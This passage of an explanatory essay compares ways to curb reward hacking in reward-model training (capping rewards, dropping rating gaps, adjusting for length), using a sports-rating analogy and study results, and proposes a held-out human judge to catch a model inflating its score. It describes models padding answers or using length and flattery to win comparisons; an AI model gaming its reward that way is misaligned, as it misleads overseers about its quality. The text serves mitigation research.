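A cap discards real differences above its limit and leaves the incentive to run up the score unchanged below it. In the Llama 2 data, merging the top two labels would remove the step where agreement rose most. In reinforcement learning, a developer can pass the reward through a function that levels off at high values. The model then gains little by padding an excellent answer, but it also gains little by improving one, and padding a mediocre answer still raises the reward.

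Dropping the margin works better in football than it would in reward learning. The score determines who wins a football game, so extra touchdowns by a team with a safe lead can't improve a rating based only on wins and losses. In preference data a judge picks the winner, and style can change that choice, as the tests with wordy answers showed. Discarding rating gaps would prevent the error in the example where length affects only the strength of the labels, but it wouldn't stop a model from winning close comparisons through length or flattery.

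Adjusting for style keeps more of the information if the developer knows which features to adjust for. In *One Bias After Another*, removing the length component raised the newer Allen Institute model's accuracy on wordy answers from 56.2% to 75.5% and barely changed its accuracy on concise ones. Fein and colleagues also had reward models pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, which puts some of the same pressure on a reward model as training does. The correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) did train language models, using PPO, and found that discouraging the reward model from relying on length worked better than adding a length penalty to an ordinary reward model.

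Length and confidence sometimes make an answer better, so a correction that removes their whole effect would penalise a necessary explanation along with padding. The correction also leaves other features unadjusted, and a model still in training can learn to exploit those instead. A developer can check for this by following Sagarin's example and keeping a second judge, preferably human raters, whose verdicts are never used in training. If the training judge rates the model further and further above its earlier versions and the second judge doesn't, the model is probably running up the score.
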